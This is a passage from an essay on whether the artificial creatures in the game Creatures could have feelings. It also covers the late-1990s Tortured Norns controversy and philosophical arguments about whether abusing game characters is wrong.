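In an earlier book, Solms also asked, "How can you have a feeling without feeling it?" McClelland (2026) quotes this question in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* and gives two answers. First, experiments seem to show that unconscious emotions can guide people's behaviour. Second, we can ask whether a state would feel good or bad if it were conscious without settling whether it is conscious. McClelland compares this with asking whether sharks see colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can rule out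 colour experience in them without knowing whether they are conscious. If McClelland is right, Solms and colleagues may have a good theory of functional valence even if their agent feels nothing.

### Returning to the place where the drug was

One possible test of whether the agent feels is the *hedonic place preference* test. At a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, it won researchers' informal poll on which single test gives the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious.

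If researchers always feed an animal in one corner of its tank, it will spend more time there, which its instinct to seek food can explain. In the hedonic version of this experiment, researchers give the animal a drug with no nutritional value, such as cocaine or morphine. Zebrafish return to the place where they received the drug. They did not evolve to seek cocaine, so it is natural to think they return because they like how it feels.

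Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass. They would place it somewhere with signals that used to accompany the relief of a need but no longer do. They expect the agent to infer that it can meet the need there, prioritise that need and keep coming back. They base this prediction on the agent's design and report no measurements of its behaviour.

They also don't think passing the test would settle whether an agent feels. They imagine a "zombie", an agent with no uncertainty and no experience, whose faulty sensor registers cocaine as nutritious. It would also return to the cocaine, and would soon run out of fuel. A zombie with accurate sensors would detect the lack of nutrition and stop returning. In their view, the evidence has to come from the mechanism that produces the behaviour. They even suggest dropping the drug, because an agent has as good a claim to feeling if someone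 merely pushes it away from its preferred state and it has to work out its condition under uncertainty.

### How a norn compares

Solms and colleagues do not discuss norns, but the published design of the first game allows a comparison with their agent:

| Feature | Solms and colleagues' agent | Norn |
|---|---|---|
| Separate needs | Yes, three | Partly; thirteen drives, but one reward chemical |
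| Gives one need priority | Yes | No; all the drives influence its choice at once |
| Infers the state of its body | Yes, from limited readings | No; its brain receives the drive levels directly |
| Confidence affects its choices | Yes | No |
| Seeks a false signal of relief | Predicted | Predicted |

A norn's drives stay separate when it chooses an action, but they share one reward chemical when it learns. The later games separate the needs further. According to Creatures Wiki, norns in *Creatures 3* have separate hungers for protein, starch and fat, and instinctively look for different foods to satisfy each. A norn that has eaten plenty of fat can therefore still be hungry for protein.

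*Creatures 3* may also come closer to giving one need priority, if the player's guide is right that pain or fear can temporarily push other drives into "backup" chemicals. For the lecturer, priority depends on the surrounding opportunities, but the guide does not say that this is true of norns.

The norn does not meet the condition about uncertainty, although some of its body is hidden from its brain. The network receives the level of hunger but not the amount of stored energy. An agent like Solms and colleagues' would use hunger as evidence about the stored energy and might come to give that evidence less weight. The norn has no estimate of its stored energy to revise. In terms of the weighted average, it has no expectation, so the hunger reading gets all the weight.

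The boundary between brain and body is also less clean in a norn. Its reward and punishment chemicals alter connections in its brain, and other chemicals control how quickly unused connections wither. One could count every receptor in the brain as part of the Markov blanket, but then the blanket would run through the network it is supposed to enclose.

Another part of Solms and colleagues' theory is that feeling is a form of arousal, and that the brain's arousal system adjusts how strongly its cells respond to their inputs. Grand and colleagues, who designed the norns, allowed a norn's genes to do something similar, with a rule that multiplies a cell's input by the level of a chemical. They mentioned controlling arousal as one of the possible uses of the brain's chemistry but did not build it, and wrote that they would wait to see "whether Nature can discover them for us". A mutation could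 in principle have produced norns whose pain made their whole brain more responsive, but there seems to be no report of one.

### Honey as a drug

Honey affects norns much like the false signal in the test. According to Creatures Wiki, it gives a false sense of being full because it contains a lot of hunger reducer for the nutrition it provides. The entry gives no figures, so this comparison with a carrot uses invented ones. It applies the first game's standard reactions and assumes that the norn stores all the glucose, so every three units of starch become two units of stored energy and release two more units of hunger reducer.

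| Food | Hunger reducer at once | Starch | Energy stored | Hunger reducer during digestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | 60 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Carrot | 30 | 60 | 40 | 40 |

A norn with a hunger of 100 immediately gets 60 units of reward from the honey and 30 from the carrot. Over the whole meal, the carrot relieves slightly more hunger (70 units against 66) and gives the norn far more energy to store. But the relief from digestion comes too late to strengthen the habit of eating carrots much, so the norn should learn to eat honey more readily.

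A norn could learn this only if its senses distinguished honey from carrots. In the first game, norns recognise classes of object, so if both were "food", a norn would learn a single habit for both. A player could get round this by supplying the honey from a machine. The published descriptions also mention no input for the norn's location, so it may be unable to prefer a place as such. This matters less, since Solms and colleagues note that an animal could just as well associate the pleasure with a sound.

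Suppose the norn's energy store is empty when it eats the honey. Its hunger falls from 100 to 34 and it stores 6 units of energy. Burning those 6 units adds 6 units of hunger, so the norn ends with a hunger of 40 and nothing in store. A second helping cuts its hunger to 0, and burning the stored energy raises it to 6. If no other gene makes it hungrier, the norn is now hardly hungry even though it is close to starving.

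Solms and colleagues' agent should eventually detect that the signal is false, because its unmet needs would grow until the readings from its body outweighed that signal. Like the zombie with the faulty sensor, the honey-eating norn gets no such correction. A Forest Norn would do somewhat better, because its body produces hunger whenever its energy store is low. It would soon be hungry again, but it would still have learned that honey brings the most relief.

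However, a faulty sensor does not show that a creature has no feelings. The human urge to breathe responds mainly to carbon dioxide, so a person who breathes pure nitrogen can pass out without feeling short of air, but we don't doubt that this person has other feelings. The norn's taste for honey is therefore weak evidence either way, because a body can mislead a creature whether or not the creature feels. On Solms and colleagues' theory, the evidence against feeling in the norn is that it makes no inferences about its body.

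### Does feeling also need a workspace or self-monitoring?

Many theories of consciousness focus more on how information moves around the mind than on bodily needs. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), the current version of Butlin and colleagues' method for assessing AI, derives its indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. Some of the most influential of these theories treat the right kind of computation as sufficient for consciousness, so under them, having a simulated body would not rule it out.

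In *global workspace theory*, which inspired the Conscious Turing Machine, processes compete in the same way for a small shared space whose contents reach every process. A system can also use the space to work through a task by calling on one specialised process after another.

The norn's attention lobe selects one class of object at a time, so objects compete for limited space. This meets the indicator of a bottleneck with selective attention, in a very simple form. But the norn has no group of specialised processes to use the result, and it cannot call up a memory or a plan and attend to that next. The bottleneck adds very little to the case that norns feel anything, because many simple devices have one. A lift controller, for example, also picks one call at a time from several.

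Other theories require a system to monitor itself. In *higher-order theories*, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. In *attention schema theory*, consciousness comes from a model the brain uses to control its own attention. The norn's network receives input about which object it is attending to, but it has no model of how its attention moves. It also doesn't check whether its perceptions are reliable, and checking wouldn't help, because the program gives it the exact class of the object in front of it.

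Solms and colleagues' agent might also fail here. They explain in a footnote that it does not represent its own uncertainty. The uncertainty is a property of its estimates, just as a photograph can be blurred without containing a picture of blur. A defender of higher-order theories could therefore accept their whole description of the agent and still conclude that it feels nothing.

### Does the body have to be alive?

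Seth doubts that computation is enough for feeling. His position, *biological naturalism*, is that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them are. He points out that simulating a thing does not generally produce it: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." A simulated character caught in the storm might seem to get wet from its own point of view, but Seth answers that this assumes the character has a point of view, which is what is in dispute.

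A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replied that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth would agree, because he accepts that simulating a computation carries it out. They disagree about whether feeling is more like addition, which a simulation can perform, or more like rain, which it can only represent.

Seth's reasons for choosing rain come from biology. He argues that a brain, unlike a computer, can't be separated into a program and a machine that runs it, because each nerve cell is also keeping itself alive. Some apparently spontaneous firing, for example, may prevent harmful chemicals from building up in the cell. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself, living things also continually rebuild their own parts and boundaries, a property called *autopoiesis*.

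Norns are an extreme case of the separation that Seth describes. An animal's brain runs on the glucose that its body regulates, whereas the computer's processor runs a norn's brain without using the norn's simulated glucose. As far as the published design shows, the processor runs the brain just as well when the norn is starving.

Seth writes that robots could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis". He is referring to robots with physical bodies, which would need actual energy and could break. In the same passage, he writes that virtual bodies should be enough if computation is enough for consciousness, but he doubts that it is. Solms and colleagues present his remark about robots as an important concession, but Seth concedes nothing about an agent whose body is simulated.

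Seth writes that his case is "not watertight" and leaves open what separates conscious living things from those that are not conscious. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them too, they would not explain why only living things could be conscious. Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon, so a very different kind of machine might qualify, though a norn running on a home computer would not.

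### Does a norn have anything at stake?

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio place less weight on life itself and more on vulnerability. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they note that people usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, ask "whose goals?", and argue that a machine should have self-preservation as its own goal, as living things do. They think a robot that could sense danger to its own existence would have to develop an "artificial equivalent of feeling" to guide its behaviour, according to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*.

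By this standard, the norn has some of the right parts. It regulates its internal levels, and it dies if its energy runs out. But nothing in its brain represents its death or survival. It learns to lower its drives, and the honey example shows that it can keep doing this until it starves.

A critic might say that a norn could not have self-preservation as a goal, because a simulated body has nothing at stake. Nothing physical breaks when a norn dies, and the player can load a saved copy.

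The point about the saved copy is the weaker of the two. If doctors could restore a person from a backup, being burned would still hurt. People also feel pain when nothing threatens their survival, as with a toothache they know to be harmless. And when a norn dies without a backup, everything it learned is lost. Solms and colleagues make a similar point when they contrast their agent with a language model, whose mistakes don't affect whether it survives.

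Stakes of this kind are very easy to create, though. A programmer could write a counter that deletes its own file when it reaches zero, and a neglected Tamagotchi dies too. If having something to lose were enough for feeling, both would have feelings.

Connecting a norn's brain to a robot would give it a physical body. A real battery would set its hunger level, and sensors in the robot's shell would set its pain level. The robot could run out of power or break, so it would have as much at stake as any machine. Yet if the robot produced the same numbers as the simulated body did, the network would do exactly the same calculations. On Solms and colleagues' theory, the change should make no difference to what the norn feels, because everything it could know about its body comes through those numbers. Seth could say that a physical body matters, but the robot's brain would still be an ordinary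 program, so adding a battery would not meet his objection either.

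## How did players abuse these creatures, and how did others react?

Slapping a norn was an ordinary part of playing *Creatures*. In *I bred a monster on my computer*, an account of the game for The Independent, the journalist Moreton (1996) complains that a norn called Mikey preferred pressing the lift button to eating and would not obey "no matter how much I slapped him". According to Creatures Wiki, probably every owner slapped a creature at some time, and some players argued that torture and discipline differed only in degree.

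Grand had expected some people to go further. In his early notes, he wrote that the game should appeal to almost everyone. Some owners might observe the creatures like wildlife, coach them at football or put clothes on them, while a thoroughly nasty one might prefer to "butcher" them. Creatures Wiki treats this as a prediction of norn torture, or at least of norn slaughter, but Grand seems to have meant it mainly as a joke about how many kinds of customer the game could attract.

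### The Tortured Norns website

The dispute began on alt.games.creatures, a newsgroup (an early internet discussion board) for players of the game. A user called NornAbuse wrote that they loved to beat their norns for no reason. Another player, who called himself AntiNorn, saw that the post was an obvious attempt to provoke people and that it got the expected angry replies. He wondered how players would react to a real website with pictures and downloadable copies of abused norns, so he put one up on GeoCities, a free web host, and called it Tortured Norns. He meant to leave it up for only a few days, but the response was so large that he kept it going.

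Most of what we know about AntiNorn comes from an interview he gave Mark Frauenfelder for Wired News, which Frauenfelder later reprinted, slightly edited, in The Magnet. AntiNorn said he was in his late twenties and serving in the US Navy.

The reprint dates the interview "6 December 30, 1998", which can't be right. AntiNorn told Frauenfelder that he expected no major changes to his site until *Creatures 2* came out, and that game reached American shops on 28 August 1998. The interview is much more likely to date from January 1998. In it, Frauenfelder mentions that he had written about norn breeders "a couple of weeks ago", and Fanlore, a wiki about the history of fan communities, dates that article to 1997 and the interview to 1998. AntiNorn also said he had been playing for a little over a year, which fits January if he started soon after the game went on sale in Britain in November 1996.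 If the interview took place in January, he probably opened the site in the last months of 1997.

### What he and others did to the norns

Besides slapping norns, people threw them to packs of grendels. Frauenfelder also asked AntiNorn about starving norns and beating them from the minute they hatched. Players who could edit genes could make a norn that was permanently drunk, afraid or in pain. Like an injection of the pain chemical, a gene that released it directly would keep the norn's pain drive high without the norn learning to avoid anything.

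AntiNorn's site offered pictures, add-on objects for torturing norns and recipes for cooking them. Its first downloadable norn was a female called Slave. According to Creatures Wiki, she had been taught to call the player's hand "God" and had a genetic alcohol problem. AntiNorn wrote that she had been beaten senseless and abused by grendels. Visitors to the original site could listen to a recording of her "being slapped to death".

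Slave, a norn, arrived in a player's world with a poison called glycotoxin in her blood. The only remedy was to inject her with a large amount of glycogen, the stored energy that kept norns alive, and keep checking its level. Feeding and petting her might not have been enough to save her.

The injections could save Slave but did not change her genes. Many players imported her, nursed her and let her mate, and her young inherited the alcohol problem. AntiNorn mocked these players, writing that they had "basically tortured generations of newborns" themselves. His jibe had some basis, because they would have had to correct the gene or keep her from breeding to avoid passing on the problem.

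An exported norn is also a file that anyone can copy, so Slave could die in AntiNorn's recording and recover on somebody else's computer. Nursing one copy back to health did not change the file on the website, and the next person to download it still got a poisoned norn.

### Threats, a petition and rescues

AntiNorn began receiving death threats almost immediately after he announced the site on the newsgroup. Frauenfelder printed one that matched the treatment of the norns step by step. Its writer promised to chain AntiNorn to a wall, beat him, inject him with painful chemicals, starve him until he was nearly dead and then let him go, so that he would know how "the little innocent defenseless norns feel".

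AntiNorn said that most of the threats came from children between 12 and 16. He didn't explain how he knew their ages. He found most of the hate mail funny, but said it was a bit sad to see children so full of hate.

Eagle Woman, who coordinated a website called the Creatures-United Tribe, started a petition to remove Tortured Norns from the Worldwide Norn Association webring. A webring was a chain of websites on one subject, each linked to the next, so a child reading about norn breeding could reach the torture site with a click or two. By her count, the petition had 60 signatures when Frauenfelder wrote about it, and the ring's owner had not removed the site. According to Fanlore, the petition failed.

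Sixty signatures is a small number for a game that had sold hundreds of thousands of copies, but it's a poor measure of how many players objected. According to AntiNorn, quite a few people on the newsgroup thought the petition would remove his site from the web altogether, and some of Eagle Woman's supporters advertised it that way. He thought some people didn't sign for this reason. He also said she never contacted him, and that he would probably have left the webring if she had asked and explained her concerns, but he said this after the petition had stalled, when he risked nothing by saying it.

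According to Creatures Wiki, some players tried to get the site closed, claiming that it broke its host's rules. But AntiNorn told Frauenfelder he was surprised that GeoCities had not approached him about the site's content, and said that CyberLife had not contacted him either. The complaints may have come after the interview, or GeoCities may have received them and done nothing.

A protest group called Equal Rights For Norns also formed. Fanlore mentions a Rights for Norns Society that grew out of the newsgroup. The two may be the same group.

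Several players downloaded the tortured norns, restored them to health and offered them on their own websites. AntiNorn approved of these players. He said that they were willing to learn genetics and object-making to treat his norns, and that he had learned a bit from talking to them.

Grand's reaction is known only secondhand, from a Fanlore article that relies on an entry in Creatures Wiki. It says he was pleased that the affair made players ask whether torturing a norn was really torture, but displeased that they seemed to care more about the norns' feelings than about AntiNorn's.

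### AntiNorn's reasons

AntiNorn told Frauenfelder that he ran the site to liven things up and give bored breeders a challenge. He thought 95 per cent of *Creatures* websites were "cutesy", with cure-all objects and norn romances, and that players had already done everything there was to do with loving and breeding norns. He also found it fascinating to be "the bad guy".

When asked if he really enjoyed torturing norns, he said he did, but that he also enjoyed breeding, teaching, observing and rehabilitating them. Other torturers occasionally wrote to him, and some of their e-mails gave him the creeps.

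Fanlore instead emphasizes his claim that he was helping people learn how to rehabilitate abused animals. It contrasts this with the site's motto, which dedicated the site to "those who love to torture their norns". The claim and the motto conflict less than they seem to, since he needed damaged norns to set anyone a challenge. But by his own account, he began with an experiment to see what players would do, and the rehabilitation came afterwards.

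He told Frauenfelder he had learned that most of the supposedly loving players were "vindictive, hateful people who lack a firm grip on reality". The threats are some evidence for this, though the people who write to a site like his are hardly a fair sample of a game's players. He also told Frauenfelder that he had expected the threats, but Creatures Wiki suggests that the scale of the reaction surprised him.

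He also wrote an article called "A definition of Norn Torture?", which used real-life analogies to examine how norn keepers treated both their norns and him.

### What exactly was wrong with it?

People who thought the site was vile disagreed about why. Many saw the norns as the victims. Whoever sent the threat that Frauenfelder printed assumed that norns feel what people do to them, and the groups that campaigned for norn rights presumably thought that norns could have rights.

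Eagle Woman's petition was about children. She said that a child who came across the site through the webring would suffer "emotional child abuse". This could be true even if norns feel nothing, because a child who loves a norn may be upset by pictures of one being beaten. Her focus on children also explains why she asked only for the site to leave the ring, which would have kept out children following the links but would not have protected the norns.

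A smaller group on the newsgroup worried about real animals and people. According to Creatures Wiki, they saw norn torture as a computerised substitute for animal abuse and feared that it would make players less sensitive to violence and more likely to act it out. They cited claims that violent criminals often begin by abusing animals. In support, the wiki describes research linking violent video games to aggressive thoughts and behaviour, though neither this research nor the claims about criminals concerned norns.

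This group was more tolerant than the others in accepting that AntiNorn could play however he liked on his own computer. They objected to his putting the results where any child could find them, and thought that software that blocked violent websites might let his site through because it was about a game. A password on the site would have met much of their complaint, but it would not have satisfied anyone who believed that the norns were suffering.

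### The newsgroup asks whether norns are alive

The argument on behalf of the norns soon became one about whether they were alive. In 1997 Grand asked the newsgroup for its views on this and remarked that there did not seem to have been many debates about it. He also told the players that his norns were "clearly in safe hands", and joked about their "barely ethical recombinant DNA research on the poor things". According to Creatures Wiki, the torture affair led to some discussion of the question and perhaps brought it into focus for the first time.

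nornagon reposted Grand's message in February 2005, and the players took up the question again. One called emmel voted half for alive and half against. Others had definitions. The Triad proposed evolution as the test and doubted that norns could evolve beyond the limits that the designers had set. bd agreed that the designers had fixed too much in advance. bd also thought that life must collect energy from its surroundings, whereas a norn with the right mutation could escape its environment altogether. The example was the "Highlander" norns, which are close to immortal.

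nornagon wanted consciousness and the ability to learn in unexpected ways. People can learn to ride a bicycle or cook a pizza, but norns will never plant seeds, because their world is too limited. emmel replied by asking what would happen to humans in a really restricted environment. This is a good objection. A person who had spent a lifetime in a bare room would not plant seeds either, so a creature's failure to do something tells us little about it unless its surroundings allow the thing to be done.

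Thomas Boschloo suggested a test modelled on Alan Turing's, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In his version, people would control some norns, with only the inputs and actions a norn has, and the computer would control the others. Boschloo suggested that if an observer could not tell the two groups apart, we should count norns as alive.

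bd answered that a person at a keyboard can also pretend to be a rock, so by the same reasoning a rock would be alive. Boschloo said that a rock gave the observer nothing to observe, and bd told him to use a beetle instead. The reply that settled the matter came later in nornagon's thread. In Turing's test, both sides try to seem as intelligent as possible, and a machine passes by reaching the human's level. In Boschloo's test, the human sinks to the norn's level, and success shows only that people can act like norns. Boschloo admitted that this was "very true". He still thought norns were very simple life forms, but did not know how to prove it.

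By then the thread had mostly moved on from torture. Boschloo had tried to bring it back by asking about an insect that someone had crippled until it had no more senses than a norn. Was it still alive, and was it right to feel bad for it as people had for the tortured norns? bd answered that bacteria are alive, so being alive doesn't depend on having a brain. That's a fair point about life, but it doesn't answer the question about sympathy, because people who pity a crippled insect do so because they think it might be able to suffer.

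*My Thoughts On Norn Torture* (2011), by another player, argues that norns are alive, since they inherit differences, need to eat and can die, but that torturing them is not wrong. It says most of the harm of torture comes from the trauma it leaves behind. A dog can learn to fear a place where someone hurt it, but according to the post, a norn can learn only from reward and punishment and cannot learn to fear something merely because it came together with pain. The post concludes that once a tortured norn has calmed down, it may have some odd habits but is no more distressed than a norn whose owner was always kind.

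The claim about fear fits what Grand and colleagues published about the first game. As far as they describe it, learning changes what a norn does but not how afraid it becomes. The claim may not hold for *Creatures 3* norns, because part of their brain sends signals to the drives. According to the post, norns do go through "immediate suffering" while someone is torturing them. Grand would not have agreed, since he thought norns were not conscious.

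*My Thoughts On Norn Torture* reports that AntiNorn had left the community by 2011. Other players still tortured norns but talked about it much less, and the campaigners for norn rights had mostly gone quiet.

### Sympathy for some creatures and not for others

Grendels have a chemistry and brain much like a norn's, and *My Thoughts On Norn Torture* calls the differences between the species superficial. Yet when SplurgyA posted an account of *Creatures* and its players on Reddit in 2021, one commenter wrote that the highlight of the game had been "beating a grendel ruthlessly" to protect some norns while it repeated "grendl dislike god". Another said this made them cackle and want to buy the game. Only one person in the exchange took the grendel's side, explaining that grendels are norns that punch other creatures whenever they try to hug them.

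In *Norn Attacks and Marine Doom*, Richard attributes players' affection for norns largely to the way the designers drew them. Norns are charming and clumsy, while grendels are ugly and hostile. A few players did like grendels. One commenter had loved the Boney Grendels, a breed that Lis Morris designed to run away when slapped.

The pets in *Dogz* and *Catz* had nothing like a norn's simulated chemistry, but they were cute, and their owners offered them to one another for adoption online. Another commenter on SplurgyA's post remembered running an adoption page with a younger sister at about age 11 or 12, along with an "anti abuse" website. This is one person's memory after more than twenty years, and the commenter didn't say what abuse the website opposed. Still, it suggests that children could feel protective of a virtual animal without simulated hormones, while the laughter about the grendel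 suggests that such hormones weren't enough to make people protective.

The time players spent with norns also matters. Richard puts a norn's full life at about 18 hours of play. A player could name it, photograph it for a virtual family album and hold a funeral with a gravestone when it died. Sharples noted in 1998 that the aim of *Creatures*, unlike that of other successful games, was to nurture, and that players had set up more than 400 websites to swap advice. AntiNorn announced his site to people who had already put many hours into keeping norns alive. Not everyone got so attached. One commenter on SplurgyA's post had cried every time a norn died, while another had felt almost nothing but frustration.

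Visitors to *Critter*, an installation by the American artist Myron Krueger, had no such history with its creature, a friendly figure on a projection screen that followed the viewer's image around. According to Richard, Krueger had not planned for it to die, but young men were so determined to destroy it that he programmed a way for them to squash it. It burst and reappeared a moment later, which made the squashing look like slapstick. Visitors had known the creature for only a few minutes, so they lost nothing by killing it.

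Players also joke about death in *The Sims*, and have long told each other how to drown a Sim by removing the ladder from the swimming pool. Players spend much longer with a Sim than they did with *Critter*, so time cannot be the whole explanation. Tone is probably part of it, because *The Sims* presents household disasters as comedy, while *Creatures* put the player in the role of a parent.

A commenter on SplurgyA's post believed that players of the two simpler *Creatures* spin-off games, designed for younger children, could not slap their norns and could only spray them with water.

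People also cared about why a norn was being hurt. One commenter recalled that norns were so eager to reach a pool of piranhas that they would bang their heads against an electric fence for a long time, and thought players had to alter the fence to give a shock before the norns would understand. Nobody in the discussion called this torture, and someone compared it to fencing cattle.

Two articles by Frauenfelder show the clearest contrast in how people reacted to starving norns. In the first, as Fanlore summarises it, players talked about the breeds and mutations they had come across, including norns that were completely paralysed and eventually starved. A few weeks later, Frauenfelder interviewed a man who was receiving death threats for, among other things, starving norns. Nobody had set out to make the paralysed norns suffer or put up a website to celebrate it.

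## Is there a moral objection to abusing a game creature?

If starvation hurts a norn, it hurts just as much whether a mutation has paralysed the norn or its owner withholds food, but only the deliberate starvation brought AntiNorn death threats. The people who sent them may have had one or more of three objections, each of which needs different evidence: that he was harming his norns, that enjoying the abuse was wrong in itself, or that it would make people crueller to real animals and to each other.

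### Could a norn matter a little?

Tomasik argues in *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?* that game characters differ from animals only in degree, because both are agents built from simple physical operations. He concludes that anyone who cares a lot about animals has some reason to care very slightly about the more elaborate characters. He compares human sentience to a boulder and the sentience of present-day characters to a grain of sand.

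People usually answer the moral objection by saying that games are fiction, like a stage play in which the sword goes under the actor's armpit. Tomasik replies that the actor is unhurt, whereas a game character really loses health points and reacts to the loss. He thinks it matters whether the program computes that reaction, so a character that screams only because an animator drew a scream is much like an actor. By this standard, slapping the norn Slave would matter far more than playing AntiNorn's recording of it, because the recording doesn't simulate the norn's chemistry or run its neural network.

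Tomasik gives most weight to characters that learn from reward and punishment, represent some experiences as good and others as bad, and share this information among their parts. He also considers planning, behaviour that seems goal-directed, and any measure of how well the character is doing. The table compares a norn, as the designers described it, with a Goomba, an enemy in *Super Mario Bros.* that walks in one direction until it hits something and then turns round.

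| Criterion | Norn | Goomba |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from reward and punishment | Yes | No |
| Represents its condition as better or worse | Yes, through its drives and two opposed chemicals | Barely; it is alive or dead |
| Shares this information among its parts | Partly; drive levels reach many brain cells | No |
| Behaves as if it had goals | Yes, through habit | No |
| Plans | No | No |

Tomasik notes that most game characters do not learn from reward, so the norn, which does, would rank high among them. But the soldiers in the shooting game *F.E.A.R.* search through their possible actions for a sequence that reaches a goal, which no norn can do. Tomasik thinks that game characters in general may be comparable to plants, and that a few highly elaborate ones might approach the simplest insects.

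His paper on reinforcement learning makes a fuller case for agents that learn as norns do. Starting from his view that sentience comes in degrees, Tomasik argues that artificial learning resembles learning in animals and that the operations they share matter to an agent's welfare. His main evidence for the resemblance is dopamine, which the brain releases in bursts that match a quantity in many learning programs:

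error = reward + γ × predicted value of the new situation − predicted value of the old one

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A norn in the first game has the reward but neither of the predictions, so it can't compute the error, which is the closest known match between such programs and brains. But Tomasik suspects that pleasure comes from the reward, not the error. After training, dopamine rises at the signal that food is coming, while people get most of their pleasure from eating it. If he is right, the norn's missing predictions matter less.

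The blog post *Do reinforcement learning systems feel pain or pleasure?* (2016) argues against inferring welfare from learning, because pleasure and pain do not depend strongly on what we expected and can occur without learning. For example, a person learns nothing new from a week-old toothache, but it still hurts. If pain and learning can occur separately, the fact that a norn learns from a slap is a poor reason to think that the slap hurts.

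If norns feel anything during a beating, it is no defence that they recover quickly and are left with no lasting trauma. Tomasik describes patients who receive midazolam, a sedative that blocks the forming of memories, before an endoscopy. German doctors reported that some patients moaned in pain and most remembered nothing afterwards, but their pain still mattered while it lasted.

### Without feelings, is there anyone to harm?

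Neely (2019), in *The Ethics of Choice in Single-Player Video Games*, ties moral standing to having interests, such as an interest in being free of pain. A rock has no interests, so it is hard to see how anyone could harm or benefit it. Pogge (2011), answering a question on a philosophy website, applies the same reasoning to video game characters, dolls and humanoid robots, and sees no moral reason to help or protect them.

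McClelland assumes that only sentient beings have interests, and considers a being that is conscious but never experiences anything as good or bad. It is hard to see how anyone could make such a being's life better or worse. If norns feel nothing at all, the objection on their behalf therefore fails completely.

Neely denies that game characters have interests because they are not real, much like people in dreams. This reason fits a character in a novel better than it fits a norn. Sherlock Holmes is hungry only if Conan Doyle wrote that he was, but the game calculates a norn's hunger whether or not anyone imagines or watches it. The argument that norns have no interests therefore has to rest on the claim that they have no feelings, which requires evidence about their design. Their design offers little evidence of feeling, since norns meet few of the proposed indicators of valence, and those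 mostly in simple forms.

Some people think a creature can have interests without having feelings. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, whom Tomasik discusses, held that every living organism has a good of its own, which others can damage whether or not it feels anything. Glycogen might likewise be good for a norn and glycotoxin bad for it, though perhaps only because people want the norn to be healthy, just as oil is good for a car only because drivers want the car to run. Taylor left open whether self-regulating machines have a good of their own.

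In Tomasik's view, "sentient" is a label we apply to physical processes, and how much we care about each process is partly up to us. He calls his own preference for complex minds a prejudice. He and his critics could therefore agree on everything about a norn's program and still disagree about how much the norn matters morally. This makes his position hard to refute, but it also means that someone who gives norns no moral weight has not overlooked a fact.

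### What if there are millions of them?

Someone who thinks norns probably feel nothing may still hesitate to abuse them, because they could be wrong. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) compares three ways to treat beings whose sentience is uncertain. We could treat them as non-sentient, treat them as sentient, or give them moral weight equal to the probability that they are sentient multiplied by the moral value they would have if they were. He finds the last two more plausible than the first.

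The following calculation uses the third method with invented numbers. Suppose there is one chance in a million that norns can suffer, and that if they can, an hour of abuse matters a thousandth as much for a norn as for a dog. Suppose also that the owners of 500,000 copies of the game each abuse ten norns for an hour. The expected harm is:

5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.005 dog-hours, or 18 seconds of abuse to one dog

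The result changes in proportion to the number of norns and to the probability:

| Norns abused for an hour | Chance of one in a million | Chance of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000036 seconds | 0.0036 seconds |
| 5 million | 18 seconds | 5 hours |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 hours | 1,000,000 hours |

A trillion norns would need far more computers than players have ever used for the game. Tomasik points out that game characters cannot greatly outnumber players, because the characters run only while someone is playing. He would worry more about a program that ran vast numbers of such agents at high speed with nobody watching.

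The figure of 18 seconds is also an average of two very different outcomes. Norns share most of their design, so if one can suffer, nearly all of them probably can. The calculation therefore describes a one-in-a-million chance of 5,000 dog-hours of harm, and otherwise no harm. It is unclear that we should treat this gamble like a certain 18 seconds of harm.

People also disagree about whether such small harms add up. Some think that no number of pinpricks could be as bad as torture. Tomasik answers that death is a severe harm to a game character, even a very simple one, because it would give up almost anything to avoid dying if it could understand the choice. He therefore thinks such deaths should add up even if pinpricks do not.

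Multiplication gives an answer for any probability above zero, even if we have little basis for choosing it. Nobody knows how to tell whether the chance for norns is one in a million or one in a trillion, yet the second figure would make the result a million times smaller. With enough creatures, even a negligible chance can outweigh harms we are sure about. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo describes a version of this problem in which huge populations of tiny animals take priority over larger animals. He calls it "Pascal's bugging", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth betting on.

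The forum discussion *Artificial Suffering and Pascal's Mugging* follows the same method to the strange conclusion that the best thing an altruist could do is run programs that store ever larger rewards. By that reasoning, a player could do enormous good by editing a norn's genes so that each pat released a million units of reward. One reply objects that the size of a number should not matter if it doesn't change how the agent behaves. Another says that people could invent an almost endless number of such wagers.

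The philosopher Jonathan Birch avoids the multiplication by asking first whether a being is a "sentience candidate", and then what precautions would be proportionate to the risk, according to *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a critical review. McClelland explains that a candidate must have a chance of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. Below that level, the number of creatures makes no difference. But someone has to set the level, and estimates of sentience are so uncertain that people may disagree about whether a creature reaches it.

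### Cruelty and character

Immanuel Kant thought that we have no duties to animals themselves, but that cruelty to animals hardens us toward other people. On this view we have an *indirect duty* to treat a dog kindly, one that concerns the dog but that we owe to human beings. The argument applies easily to norns because it doesn't require them to feel anything, but it holds only if abusing them hardens people.

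In his short answer, Pogge gave another reason to leave the creatures alone. He wrote that each of us "presumably has better things to do" to improve ourselves or the world. That is usually true of time spent torturing norns, but it is also usually true of time spent breeding them or playing cards. His reason therefore supports spending less time on games in general and has little to do with cruelty.

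The philosopher Christopher Bartel argues that cruelty might be different because of the attitude it expresses. Burning an old photograph to clear out a cupboard is harmless, but burning a photograph of Martin Luther King out of hatred expresses an attitude that we can condemn, even though the paper feels nothing. He applies this to players of *Red Dead Redemption 2* who posted videos of themselves beating up a character who campaigns for women's right to vote, since they may have felt real contempt for feminists even though the violence was fictional.

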